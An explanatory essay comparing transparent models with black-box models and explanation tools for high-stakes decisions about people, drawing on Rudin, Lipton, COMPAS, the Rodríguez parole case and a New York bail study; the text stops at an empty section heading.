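# Transparent models or debugging tools for black boxes in high-stakes decisions about people

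## Models that decide about people, and two ways to inspect them

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail and whose benefits stop. A model is a procedure that turns recorded facts about a person (the inputs) into a number or a category (the output). A computer usually sets the details of the procedure by fitting it to past cases, which is called training. A decision is high-stakes when the result seriously affects someone's liberty, health, money, work or benefits.

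Researchers and regulators disagree about which models belong in high-stakes decisions about people. Some would allow only transparent models, in which a person can follow how the inputs become the output. Rudin (2018) defends this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explanations of opaque models are often unreliable and that transparent models often predict just as well. Others would also allow models that nobody can read, provided that the tools for explaining and debugging them have passed their own tests. People can therefore inspect a model either by reading it or by probing it with a separate tool.

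An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know the main reasons and what would reverse the decision. As Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, knowing the reasons also lets the applicant contest a refusal that rests on a false premise, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else.

Different people need different explanations of a lender's model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who wants to check one recommendation, perhaps against similar past applicants, and an executive who wants assurance that the recommendations are reasonable in most cases. A developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident in order to improve it, and a regulator needs to understand the whole system well enough to judge whether it complies with the law. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio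 and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, sorts such needs by scope. Customers mostly want a local explanation, which accounts for one output, while developers, validators and regulators want a global one, which describes how the model behaves overall.

### How a score becomes a refusal

Suppose the lender uses a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

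risk score = 50 + 8 × missed payments − 2 × years in the job

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 60. An applicant with three missed payments and four years in the job scores 50 + 24 − 8 = 66 and is refused. With two missed payments, the same person would score 58 and get the loan.

The numbers 50, 8 and −2 come from past loans. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights that make the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the recorded outcomes as small as possible. The lender sets the limit of 60 separately. As Lipton explains, a model yields only a prediction, and automating a decision also requires a decision rule, often a threshold. If the lender raised the limit to 66, this applicant would get the loan with the model unchanged.

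The applicant can find answers to much of what they might ask in that one line of arithmetic. One missed payment offsets four years in the job. With the same job history, the applicant would qualify with two or fewer missed payments. Seven years in the job would also be enough with the same payment history, since 50 + 24 − 14 = 60. Counterfactual explanations are statements like these last two, which describe how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision.

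We can't tell from the formula why time in a job should matter, or whether staying longer makes anyone likelier to repay. The weights measure associations, and they depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

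Real credit scores work much like this toy model. Logistic regression passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability between 0 and 1. In a 2011 report that Lipton cites, the American credit-scoring company FICO named interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression. A scoring system is simpler still, with few inputs and whole-number points. Rudin reproduces one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Five yes-or-no items about age and prior arrests each add or subtract one point. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 to 95.3%.

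### Grouping people with k-means

K-means clustering, another staple of introductory courses, does a different job. It sorts people into k groups of similar cases, where the analyst chooses k:

1. Choose k starting centres, for instance k people at random.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

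For example, six borrowers have 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 missed payments, and the two starting centres are at 0 and 1. On the first pass, only the borrower with no missed payments is nearest to 0, so the other five go to the centre at 1. The centres then move to the averages of their groups, 0 and 4.8. The borrowers with 1 and 2 missed payments are now nearer to 0, so they switch groups, and the centres move to 1 and 7. Nobody switches on the next pass, so the procedure stops. It always stops eventually because no pass can increase the total squared distance between people and their centres, but different starting centres can lead to different groups.

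Those steps don't use any record of who repaid, and k-means doesn't predict anything. To make decisions with it, someone has to choose a rule for each group, such as refusing everyone in the group whose past members defaulted most often, and justify that rule separately.

K-means may not count as transparent, even though it has only four short steps. With one input, the border between two groups is a single number (four missed payments, in the example), but with thirty inputs, the nearest centre depends on all thirty at once. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* that there may be no concise way to explain why a person was put in a particular group. They replace the centres with a small tree of cut-offs, each on one input, so that at most k − 1 comparisons explain any assignment.

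Using a tree to define the groups makes them looser. For two groups, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a single well-chosen cut-off keeps the total squared distance within four times the best possible. Their guarantee weakens for more groups, and they construct a dataset on which the ratio of any such tree's total to the best possible must grow with the number of groups.

### Rule lists, trees and added curves

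A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader checks in order, stopping at the first that applies. Rudin gives an example with three rules, fitted to criminal records from Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

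CORELS, the algorithm that produced that list, searches for the list with the lowest sum of the error rate on the training data and a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) includes lists for several penalties on similar data. The lists have three or four rules at a penalty of 0.005, but only one at 0.02, which predicts a new offence for anyone with more than three priors.

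A decision tree also consists of conditions, but they branch. A loan tree might first split applicants by whether they have missed more than two payments, and then split only those who have by years in their job. To find one person's output, a reader follows a single path from the top of the tree to an end point, or leaf. Older tree-building algorithms add one split at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin complains that they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

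An explainable boosting machine (EBM) keeps the addition of a linear regression and replaces each straight line with a curve. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, each f is the curve for one input, β₀ is a constant, and E[y] is the expected outcome. The function g links the sum to that outcome, for example through the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. In the loan case, the curve for missed payments might rise only slightly at the first and steeply at the third. To score an applicant, the computer looks up one value on each curve and adds them.

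The training algorithm for an EBM cycles through the inputs. For each input, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), it fits a small tree to the remaining errors using that input alone, then updates the errors before moving to the next input. Each step is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. An EBM can also include terms for chosen pairs of inputs, which are harder to read than single-input curves but can still be charted.

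### More powerful models, and two kinds of black box

Gradient-boosted trees also fit small trees to the remaining errors, but each tree can combine several inputs. The output may be the sum of hundreds of these trees, so no short set of curves can summarise it. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different sample of the data. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step between layers.

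Language models are very large neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that these models draw each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can lead to different outputs. An applicant who submitted the same form twice could get two different answers.

Models like these are black boxes because they are too complicated for a person to follow. Rudin also uses the term for a model whose owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, and its vendor does not publish the model. Rudin thinks, judging from the documentation, that people could follow the model if it were public. The loan score above would also be a black box to an applicant whose lender refused to reveal the weights. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does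 not make the model less complicated. Anyone can download the weights of an open language model, but they still can't follow how it reaches an output.

Definitions of the key terms vary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" to mean being able to give reasons for its output. They note that the American standards institute NIST has defined the two words the other way round.

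### What a person can follow

Lipton divides transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand how it behaves and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

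The two-input loan score has all three properties. With 500 inputs, the regression would lose simulatability, though each weight would still mean something. Replacing missed payments with a heavily engineered quantity would remove decomposability too. The mathematics of least squares still holds after both changes, as long as no input merely duplicates others. Like the 500-input regression, an EBM with forty curves is decomposable, but hardly anyone could calculate its output in their head.

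Simulatability is harder to judge for trees, because a tree with thousands of branches may be too big to take in while the path for one applicant is a dozen conditions long. For such reasons, Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and suggests that a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable methods, accordingly capped the depth of its standard decision trees. A rule of "only transparent models" is therefore incomplete until it specifies how large the model may be and who has to be able to follow it.

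### Explaining a decision, finding a fault, showing fitness for use

Arguments about inspection often treat three separate tasks as one. One is explaining a single decision. This is trivial for the loan score, where missed payments added 24 points, years in the job took off 8, and one fewer missed payment would have reversed the result. For a black box, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. It may be a counterfactual or a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. The explanation's value depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes.

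An explanation can be faithful to a bad model. Suppose the weight of 8 came from years in which the bank's software recorded late payments as missed. The applicant would get an accurate explanation of a wrongful refusal. Uncovering the error is a separate task, fault-finding. A common target is the spurious signal, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Lipton imagines a set of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on test images from the same collection.

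A debugging tool is a method for finding such faults in a trained model. The second camp's position depends on verified tools. A tool is verified if researchers have measured its detection and false alarm rates on models with known faults, or have proved its output correct.

Showing that a model is fit for use takes in more than either. American banking regulators set out their view of it in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a joint document with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They divide validation into three parts:

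- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. For some models, the agencies accept, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than an examination of the theory.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the outputs match what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still performs as products, clients and markets change.

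The agencies also warn that even a sound, accurate model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it. Using a score built on car loans to judge mortgages would be one example. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, leaves out generative and agentic AI, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

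Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Years of repayment data can show that a boosted-tree model predicts defaults well, but they do not provide a reason for refusing a particular applicant. A faithful counterfactual for one applicant gives the regulator almost no information about how the model treats other applicants. Someone reading a transparent model can determine how it reached a decision and, if they know what to look for, spot some of its faults. They cannot establish from reading it that its predictions are accurate, so a lender still has to check even a two-line formula against outcomes.

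### A disputed boundary

Reading a model also overlaps with explaining it afterwards. Lipton (2016), in the first version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, already called the division useful but "not absolute". Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of a very large decision tree. Every condition in it is visible, but the tree makes little sense to anyone until a person or a program extracts, after training, the few rules that matter for the case at hand. Counterfactuals are another overlap, because a separate algorithm usually generates them after training, yet they are true of the model's behaviour, though each covers only one case.

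Sokol and Vogt prefer to sort explanations by where their information comes from. An explanation may draw directly on the model or on a stand-in, such as a simpler model that imitates the original. They share Rudin's worry about using stand-ins in high-stakes settings, since nothing guarantees that a stand-in imitates the original faithfully. But they also hold that transparency is not enough for understanding, which depends on the audience. They cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people looking at a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the input at the top as the most important, though it isn't always.

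Under this classification, a program that extracts the relevant rules from a large decision tree belongs with transparent models, as the tree does, even though the program runs after training. A small, readable tree that imitates a neural network belongs with the debugging tools for black boxes.

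## The case for allowing only transparent models

Rudin's argument against black boxes begins with stand-ins like that small tree, which she describes as the usual kind of explanation. If a stand-in always matched the black box, the lender could use it instead. Otherwise, the stand-in disagrees with the black box about some applicants, and for those people the explanation is wrong.

If the stand-in model used to explain a lender's black box agrees with it 90% of the time, 1,000 of 10,000 applicants will get reasons for a decision the black box did not make. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust such explanations, or the black box behind them. That goes a little too far, because anyone who can run both models on an application can check whether they agree, and so identify the 1,000. But this check compares only outputs, and two models can reach the same output by relying on different inputs.

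Rudin's example is a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, so a stand-in built to explain the model could closely match its predictions using a rule that predicts arrest for black defendants. A defendant would then hear that race was the reason, although the original model never used race as an input. Rudin would rather people call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions".

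An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps shade the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which pixels matter, but not why those pixels count towards a dog or a flute. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. A team that suspects a fault also has to troubleshoot two models, the original and the one that explains it.

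Some defenders of black boxes reply that a refused applicant needs only a counterfactual, a change that would have reversed the decision. Rudin points out that there are usually several. An applicant might be approved after cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or after taking a job that pays $500 more a week. Which is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, and the lender knows little about them. With the two-input loan formula, the applicant could work out all the changes that would lead to approval and choose among them.

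### Facts the score leaves out

Judges often know things that are not in the database. COMPAS reoffending scores, for instance, leave out the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a defendant in Broward County, Florida, who was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier offences, and got the lowest possible score, 1 out of 10.

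Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, argue that a judge who can't see how many points age or criminal history contributed to a risk score can't tell how much to adjust it for a fact it omits, such as a new drug treatment programme. The judge can set the score aside and rely on private judgement, which is also opaque. Otherwise the judge can more or less follow the score, in which case a score that the courts call advisory determines the outcome.

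A points system makes the adjustment easier. The risks printed beside the five-item score for reoffending all fit one formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total))

A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 0 means 26.9%. Being 40 or older takes off one point. A judge who thinks that finishing a treatment programme matters as much as being 40 or older can take off another point and read the new risk from the table. The judge is still guessing that the two matter equally, but a lawyer can see that guess and dispute it.

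Knowing what a model leaves out doesn't help if the law forbids officials to adjust for it. The news organisation ProPublica reports that in Louisiana, only prisoners whom an algorithm rates low risk now qualify for parole. Opponents object that the rating leaves out prisoners' efforts to better themselves (WWNO, 2025). Publishing the score would let prisoners see that omission, but the parole board still couldn't correct for it.

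### Mistakes on the form

People type many of the 130 or more COMPAS inputs in by hand. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

So nearly three in four forms would contain an error. That figure depends heavily on the number of inputs. In their 2020 article, Rudin and colleagues accept that the COMPAS score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 questions. The chance of an error is about 23% with 26 inputs and 3% with three. Many errors would also be too small to change a decision.

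Short, public scores can be wrong too, but Rudin and colleagues argue that errors are much harder to find in a complicated model. They describe a Californian court that used a very simple scoring system, where someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The man was released before his trial and murdered a bystander. In the Broward data, they noticed several people with long records and the lowest score, including a man with a history of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. They suspect that entries were wrong or missing, but they could not check because the formula is secret.

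The best-documented case is that of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. The parole board turned him down in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the official who filled in his form had wrongly ticked "yes" on one question. Rodríguez found the mistake, but he could not calculate how it had affected his score because COMPAS's weights were secret.

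He got round this by comparing forms with other prisoners. The sociology site The Society Pages reproduces his account. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19, about whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 when an official reassessed him and changed that answer from "yes" to "no". Rodríguez still could not get anyone to correct his form. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he went back to the parole board with the same faulty score and argued for release in spite of it. He won, and left prison in May 2017.

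Rodríguez could always see his answers, but he did not know the weight on question 19. With it, he could have shown that the tick he complained about mattered. The question would still have asked for an official's opinion, though, and a transparent model can have inputs that are just as subjective.

### Does COMPAS depend on race?

Secrecy also made it hard to settle a public argument about COMPAS. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 Broward defendants with their later records, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among people with no new offence within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

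ProPublica then fitted a logistic regression to the scores. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for prior offences, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, rejected the finding of bias, and its *Response to ProPublica* cites misspecified regression models among the errors.

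Rudin treats that regression as another unfaithful approximation of COMPAS. It includes race and fits the scores, but this does not show that COMPAS uses race. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that race is not among the 137 questions. If COMPAS depends on age in a way that the regression doesn't capture, and black defendants are younger on average, the regression can attribute an effect of age to race.

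To test this, Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three sub-scores, but withholds the weights. The lowest scores at each age don't fall along a straight line, as they should if the formula were linear in age. For general reoffending, the lowest raw score drops by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. The researchers subtracted this curve from everyone's score and trained several models to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions. The typical error of boosted trees, for example, fell only from 0.520 to 0.506.

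Rudin, Wang and Coker conclude that COMPAS has at most a weak dependence on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, and call this a hypothesis. They had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use, and their models poorly predicted the part of the score that age didn't explain. They also fault ProPublica for assuming that the effect of age is linear, but its published regression table sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Their general objection still holds, because the bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. ProPublica's error rates don't depend on the regression.

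Northpointe answered in 2020 that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that age may indeed enter the formula non-linearly. By then, researchers had spent years inferring from scatter plots what a published formula would have shown directly. Even with the formula, they would still have had to argue about whether unequal error rates are fair.

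### Three rules against 137 questions

Courts might have reason to accept these drawbacks if COMPAS predicted much better than any model people can read. Rudin could test this with CORELS, the rule-list algorithm that produced the three-rule list in the first section from the Broward records. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

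Written as a formula, the sum that CORELS minimises is

(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, a three-rule list with an error rate of 33.5% costs 0.335 + 0.03 = 0.365. To break even, a fourth rule has to get some 62 more of the roughly 6,200 training cases right.

The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can discard most of them without evaluating them individually. Only the first rule that applies to a case determines its prediction, so later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Those mistakes, plus the penalty for the rules so far, give a lower bound on the total penalty of every longer list that starts the same way. If that bound is higher than the total penalty of the best list found so far, CORELS discards all of those longer lists. When no lists remain to check, the best one found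 is provably optimal for the given data, λ and set of conditions. If it predicts badly, the analyst knows that the fault lies with short rule lists rather than the search. Rudin says that the Broward problem took under a minute.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* compares such lists with COMPAS on people whose records CORELS had not used in training. Most of the lists differed from the one above only in using ages 21 to 22 in the second rule. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. No other method in the comparison, including random forests and boosted trees, did better than the lists by a statistically significant margin. A shorter list that does not use sex did about as well. It predicts arrest for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

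Neither result is impressive, since 46% of the people in the data reoffended and predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time. CORELS also had the advantage of learning from Broward's records, whereas experts designed COMPAS for general use. The rule lists produce more false alarms among black defendants, the same pattern ProPublica found in COMPAS, even though race is not an input. Black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences on average, which may explain the pattern in both the rule lists and COMPAS.

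The comparison shows only that, on this dataset, the 137 questions and the secret formula did not measurably improve the accuracy of predictions about who would reoffend. Rudin and her co-authors don't propose that courts adopt these rules. In 2020 they wrote that they do not favour decisions based only on age and criminal history for any purpose.

### Points and credit

RiskSLIM does for points systems what CORELS does for rule lists. It produced the five-item score for reoffending. Each input gets a whole number of points between −10 and 10, and the algorithm minimises

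(average logistic loss) + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

Logistic loss is small when the score gives a high probability to what happened and large when it confidently predicts the opposite. Rudin reports that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression, a seemingly easier way to get whole numbers, tends to reduce accuracy. Doctors have long built such scores by hand. One of her collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before RiskSLIM helped him finish.

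In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a public competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a transparent additive model, which won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. She says that black boxes performed no better on the data. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of her keynote that April, adds that her group matched the black boxes' performance with scoring systems that fit on a single slide. This evidence covers only one dataset and comes from the winner's account, but it does show that the organisers had assumed a trade-off between accuracy and transparency without testing for it.

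Rudin argues that when data are noisy, many different models fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She also gives a practical reason from her work on New York City's electricity grid, where she used records going back to the 1890s to try to predict which manholes would fail. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Cleaning and rebuilding the data after people had looked at what the models were doing produced larger gains. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls that the black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she showed the engineers simple models, they found mistakes in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose above anything the black boxes had reached. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset would miss that benefit.

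### Two proposed mandates and a stricter rule

Rudin proposes two rules that governments could adopt. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model with the same performance exists. A company that sold a black box anyway could face something like a charge of false advertising. The second, weaker rule would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to publish how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. That would force them to try such methods, and critics could attack a half-hearted attempt.

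Under the ban, regulators would still have to decide whether a small gain in accuracy justifies a black box, and what counts as transparent. The half-point gap between COMPAS and CORELS is a tie, because accuracy varied by nearly two points between test samples, but a bank with millions of loans could reliably measure a much smaller gap. Rudin's definition of transparency is broad and varies by field. It covers rule lists, additive models and neural networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. At the loose end of her spectrum are models whose output only has to rise as one input rises, so a vendor could add one such constraint to a thousand boosted trees and call the result interpretable.

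A stricter rule, which Rudin does not propose, would allow only models as simple as linear regression or k-means. This would spare regulators from comparing accuracy, which requires choosing a measure, deciding how small a difference counts as a tie, and judging whether a vendor tried hard enough to build a transparent alternative. They could approve or reject a model based on its form before a lender used it.

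Suppose a lender's boosted trees and an EBM each classify 82% of past applicants correctly, and a linear regression classifies 80% correctly. Under the conditional ban, the lender would have to replace the trees with the EBM. With only a reporting duty, it could keep the trees but would have to publish the EBM's 82%. The strict rule would exclude both the trees and the EBM, and the regression would misclassify 200 more people in every 10,000. Some of them would be good borrowers whom the lender refused, and others would receive loans they couldn't repay.

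Those errors come from the form of the model. The loan formula in the first section subtracts two points for every year in a job, whether it is the first or the twentieth. An analyst can reduce the errors by adding inputs such as "less than a year in the job", but with a dozen of these, the regression has practically the same curve as an EBM. The regulator would then still be arguing case by case, this time about how much preparation of the inputs to allow.

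The strict rule doesn't guarantee readability either. A regression with 500 inputs would pass, as would a k-means grouping on 30 inputs that nobody can explain concisely. COMPAS itself might pass, since Northpointe has described it as little more than logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables, according to the 2020 article by Rudin and colleagues. A rule about form would therefore also need to limit the model's size and require its publication, because the lack of publication was what hurt Rodríguez.

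### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have reason to object to publishing their models, since hardly anyone would pay for a licence to use three rules that a judge can memorise, and secrecy lets a company earn back its research spending. The courts have protected that interest. Chan (2024) recounts how the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused a defendant named Loomis access to the workings of COMPAS because they were a trade secret.

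Rudin and colleagues grant that COMPAS took years of painstaking work and that protecting such an investment seems reasonable. But they argue that the justice system doesn't need the investment, because free methods predict equally well and academics have always been willing to do the work. If a developer does need to be paid, Rudin suggests paying a lump sum and then making the model public. A patent could also protect a model without hiding it, and by 2020 Northpointe was trying to publish its model under one. According to the intellectual property blog Written Description (2017), the legal scholar Natalie Ram has also argued that technologies of this kind don't need trade secrecy for efficient innovation.

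These replies are strongest for criminal justice, where researchers can get public records and transparent models already exist. They are weaker where a company owns the data and has to keep the model up to date, and Rudin concedes that an overly broad ban could drive companies away from useful work.

Rudin's deeper objection is to the incentives of the companies that sell these models. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a wrong score, while the company that sold it loses nothing. Companies that keep their formulas secret may also have a reason to make them needlessly complex, since outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a short one. Northpointe says in its defence that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. Rudin and her co-authors reply that this access does not extend to the person being scored.

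The other common objection is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a score open to gaming is probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, the steps that improve the score should also make the applicant a better borrower, which the lender should welcome.

Rudin's reply works for some inputs. Nobody can change their age or delete an arrest, and paying bills on time is what lenders want. It works less well for answers that nobody can verify. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and anyone who knew the weight on that question would know what to answer. The reply also requires inputs that cause the outcome, which Rudin notes elsewhere in the same article a purely predictive model does not need. A borrower who stays in a job only to gain points may be no more likely to repay, and as more people do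 so, the input will predict repayment less well. Designers of a public score therefore have to prefer inputs that are hard to fake or worth improving, even when another input would predict better.

### Where Rudin would still allow a black box

Rudin has always allowed exceptions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)*, which she co-wrote, rules out black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and expresses doubt that they ever are necessary. According to INFORMS, she argued in her April 2026 keynote that nothing justifies defaulting to a black box in areas with uncertain outcomes, such as lending and criminal justice, when transparent models perform just as well.

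She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output. She told AIhub in August 2026 that a black box is acceptable for outlining the organs in a medical scan because a human can fix the outline afterwards. A judge can't check a prediction that someone will reoffend in the same way, because there is no known outcome to compare it with.

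In the same interview, Rudin said that researchers have no idea how to make language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. This leaves a gap in her programme. A bank that predicts defaults from a table of payment records can choose from plenty of interpretable models, but a welfare office that wants software to read claimants' letters may have no alternative to a language model. Rudin's conditional ban would then allow the office to use the black box.

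## The case for powerful models with tested tools

Rudin would let the welfare office use a language model only because no readable model can do the job. Defenders of powerful models go further, arguing that if a black box makes fewer mistakes about people than the alternatives do, those people are better off with it even when a readable model exists. For example, a defendant whom a judge would wrongly have jailed gains more from a correct prediction than from a clear explanation of a wrong one.

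### Accuracy as something owed to the person judged

The best-known evidence comes from bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained gradient-boosted trees on part of the data to predict missed court dates from the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They then applied the model to cases outside the training data.

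Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy of jailing people strictly in order of predicted risk. Missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. They call missed court dates "crime", their shorthand for the outcome the judge has to predict, but rearrests also fell in the simulation.

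A weakness of these figures is that the records contain outcomes only for people whom judges released, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Judges also see things that the data leave out, such as whether a defendant's family came to the hearing. If they jailed the people who looked worse in person, the released defendants were safer than jailed defendants with the same paper record, and the model would underestimate the danger of releasing the jailed ones.

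Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using differences between judges, to whom courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. The researchers can have the model pick the ten riskiest of the 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judges released. Everyone in the comparison was released, so every outcome is on record. However, this method can only test which additional defendants to jail. Both headline figures also require releasing people whom judges jailed, and the researchers had to assume that these people would have had the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. They checked how sensitive the gains were to that assumption, but past records can't show whether it holds.

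Later work supports the claim that judges predict badly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

Those who favour transparent models can accept all of this. The bail study's main comparison is between boosted trees and judges, which doesn't measure how much accuracy a readable model would give up. A points system might capture most of the same gain, as the three-rule list did against COMPAS in Broward County.

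The simulation also assumes that the model's ranking decides who goes to jail, whereas courts usually give a judge a recommendation. Albright (2024) compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50%. Albright argues that this happens because the recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the released person is later arrested for a violent offence. If so, the algorithm changed judges' incentives as well as their information, and the simulation doesn't include that effect.

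### Judges and doctors are opaque too

The usual alternative to a black box is a person, whose reasoning can't be directly inspected either. The philosopher Alex John London made this comparison for medicine in 2019. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often goes beyond what any trial has tested, using associations built up over years of practice. It may be unclear what information the doctor used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would reach the same conclusion.

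The reasons people give for their decisions may be wrong. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and hide this, even from themselves, by inventing explanations afterwards. A judge's stated reason for denying bail is then a post-hoc explanation, and we don't know how closely it matches the judge's actual reasoning. A model is easier to check in one respect, because a lender can run the same application through its boosted trees again with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. A judge can't be tested this way because they would remember the first version.

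Hatherley and colleagues call this a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but point out that one can accept it and still prefer a readable system when one is available. They also distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A judge's stated reasons can fail as an explanation and still be useful as a justification. An appeal court can decide whether those reasons, if true, would support jailing the defendant, whereas a risk score alone gives it no reasons to assess.

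One judge's odd belief about defendants affects that judge's cases, and other judges may not share it. A fault in a model that a whole city uses affects every defendant the fault applies to, but if someone finds it, the city can correct it everywhere at once.

### How a simple rule can hurt disadvantaged applicants

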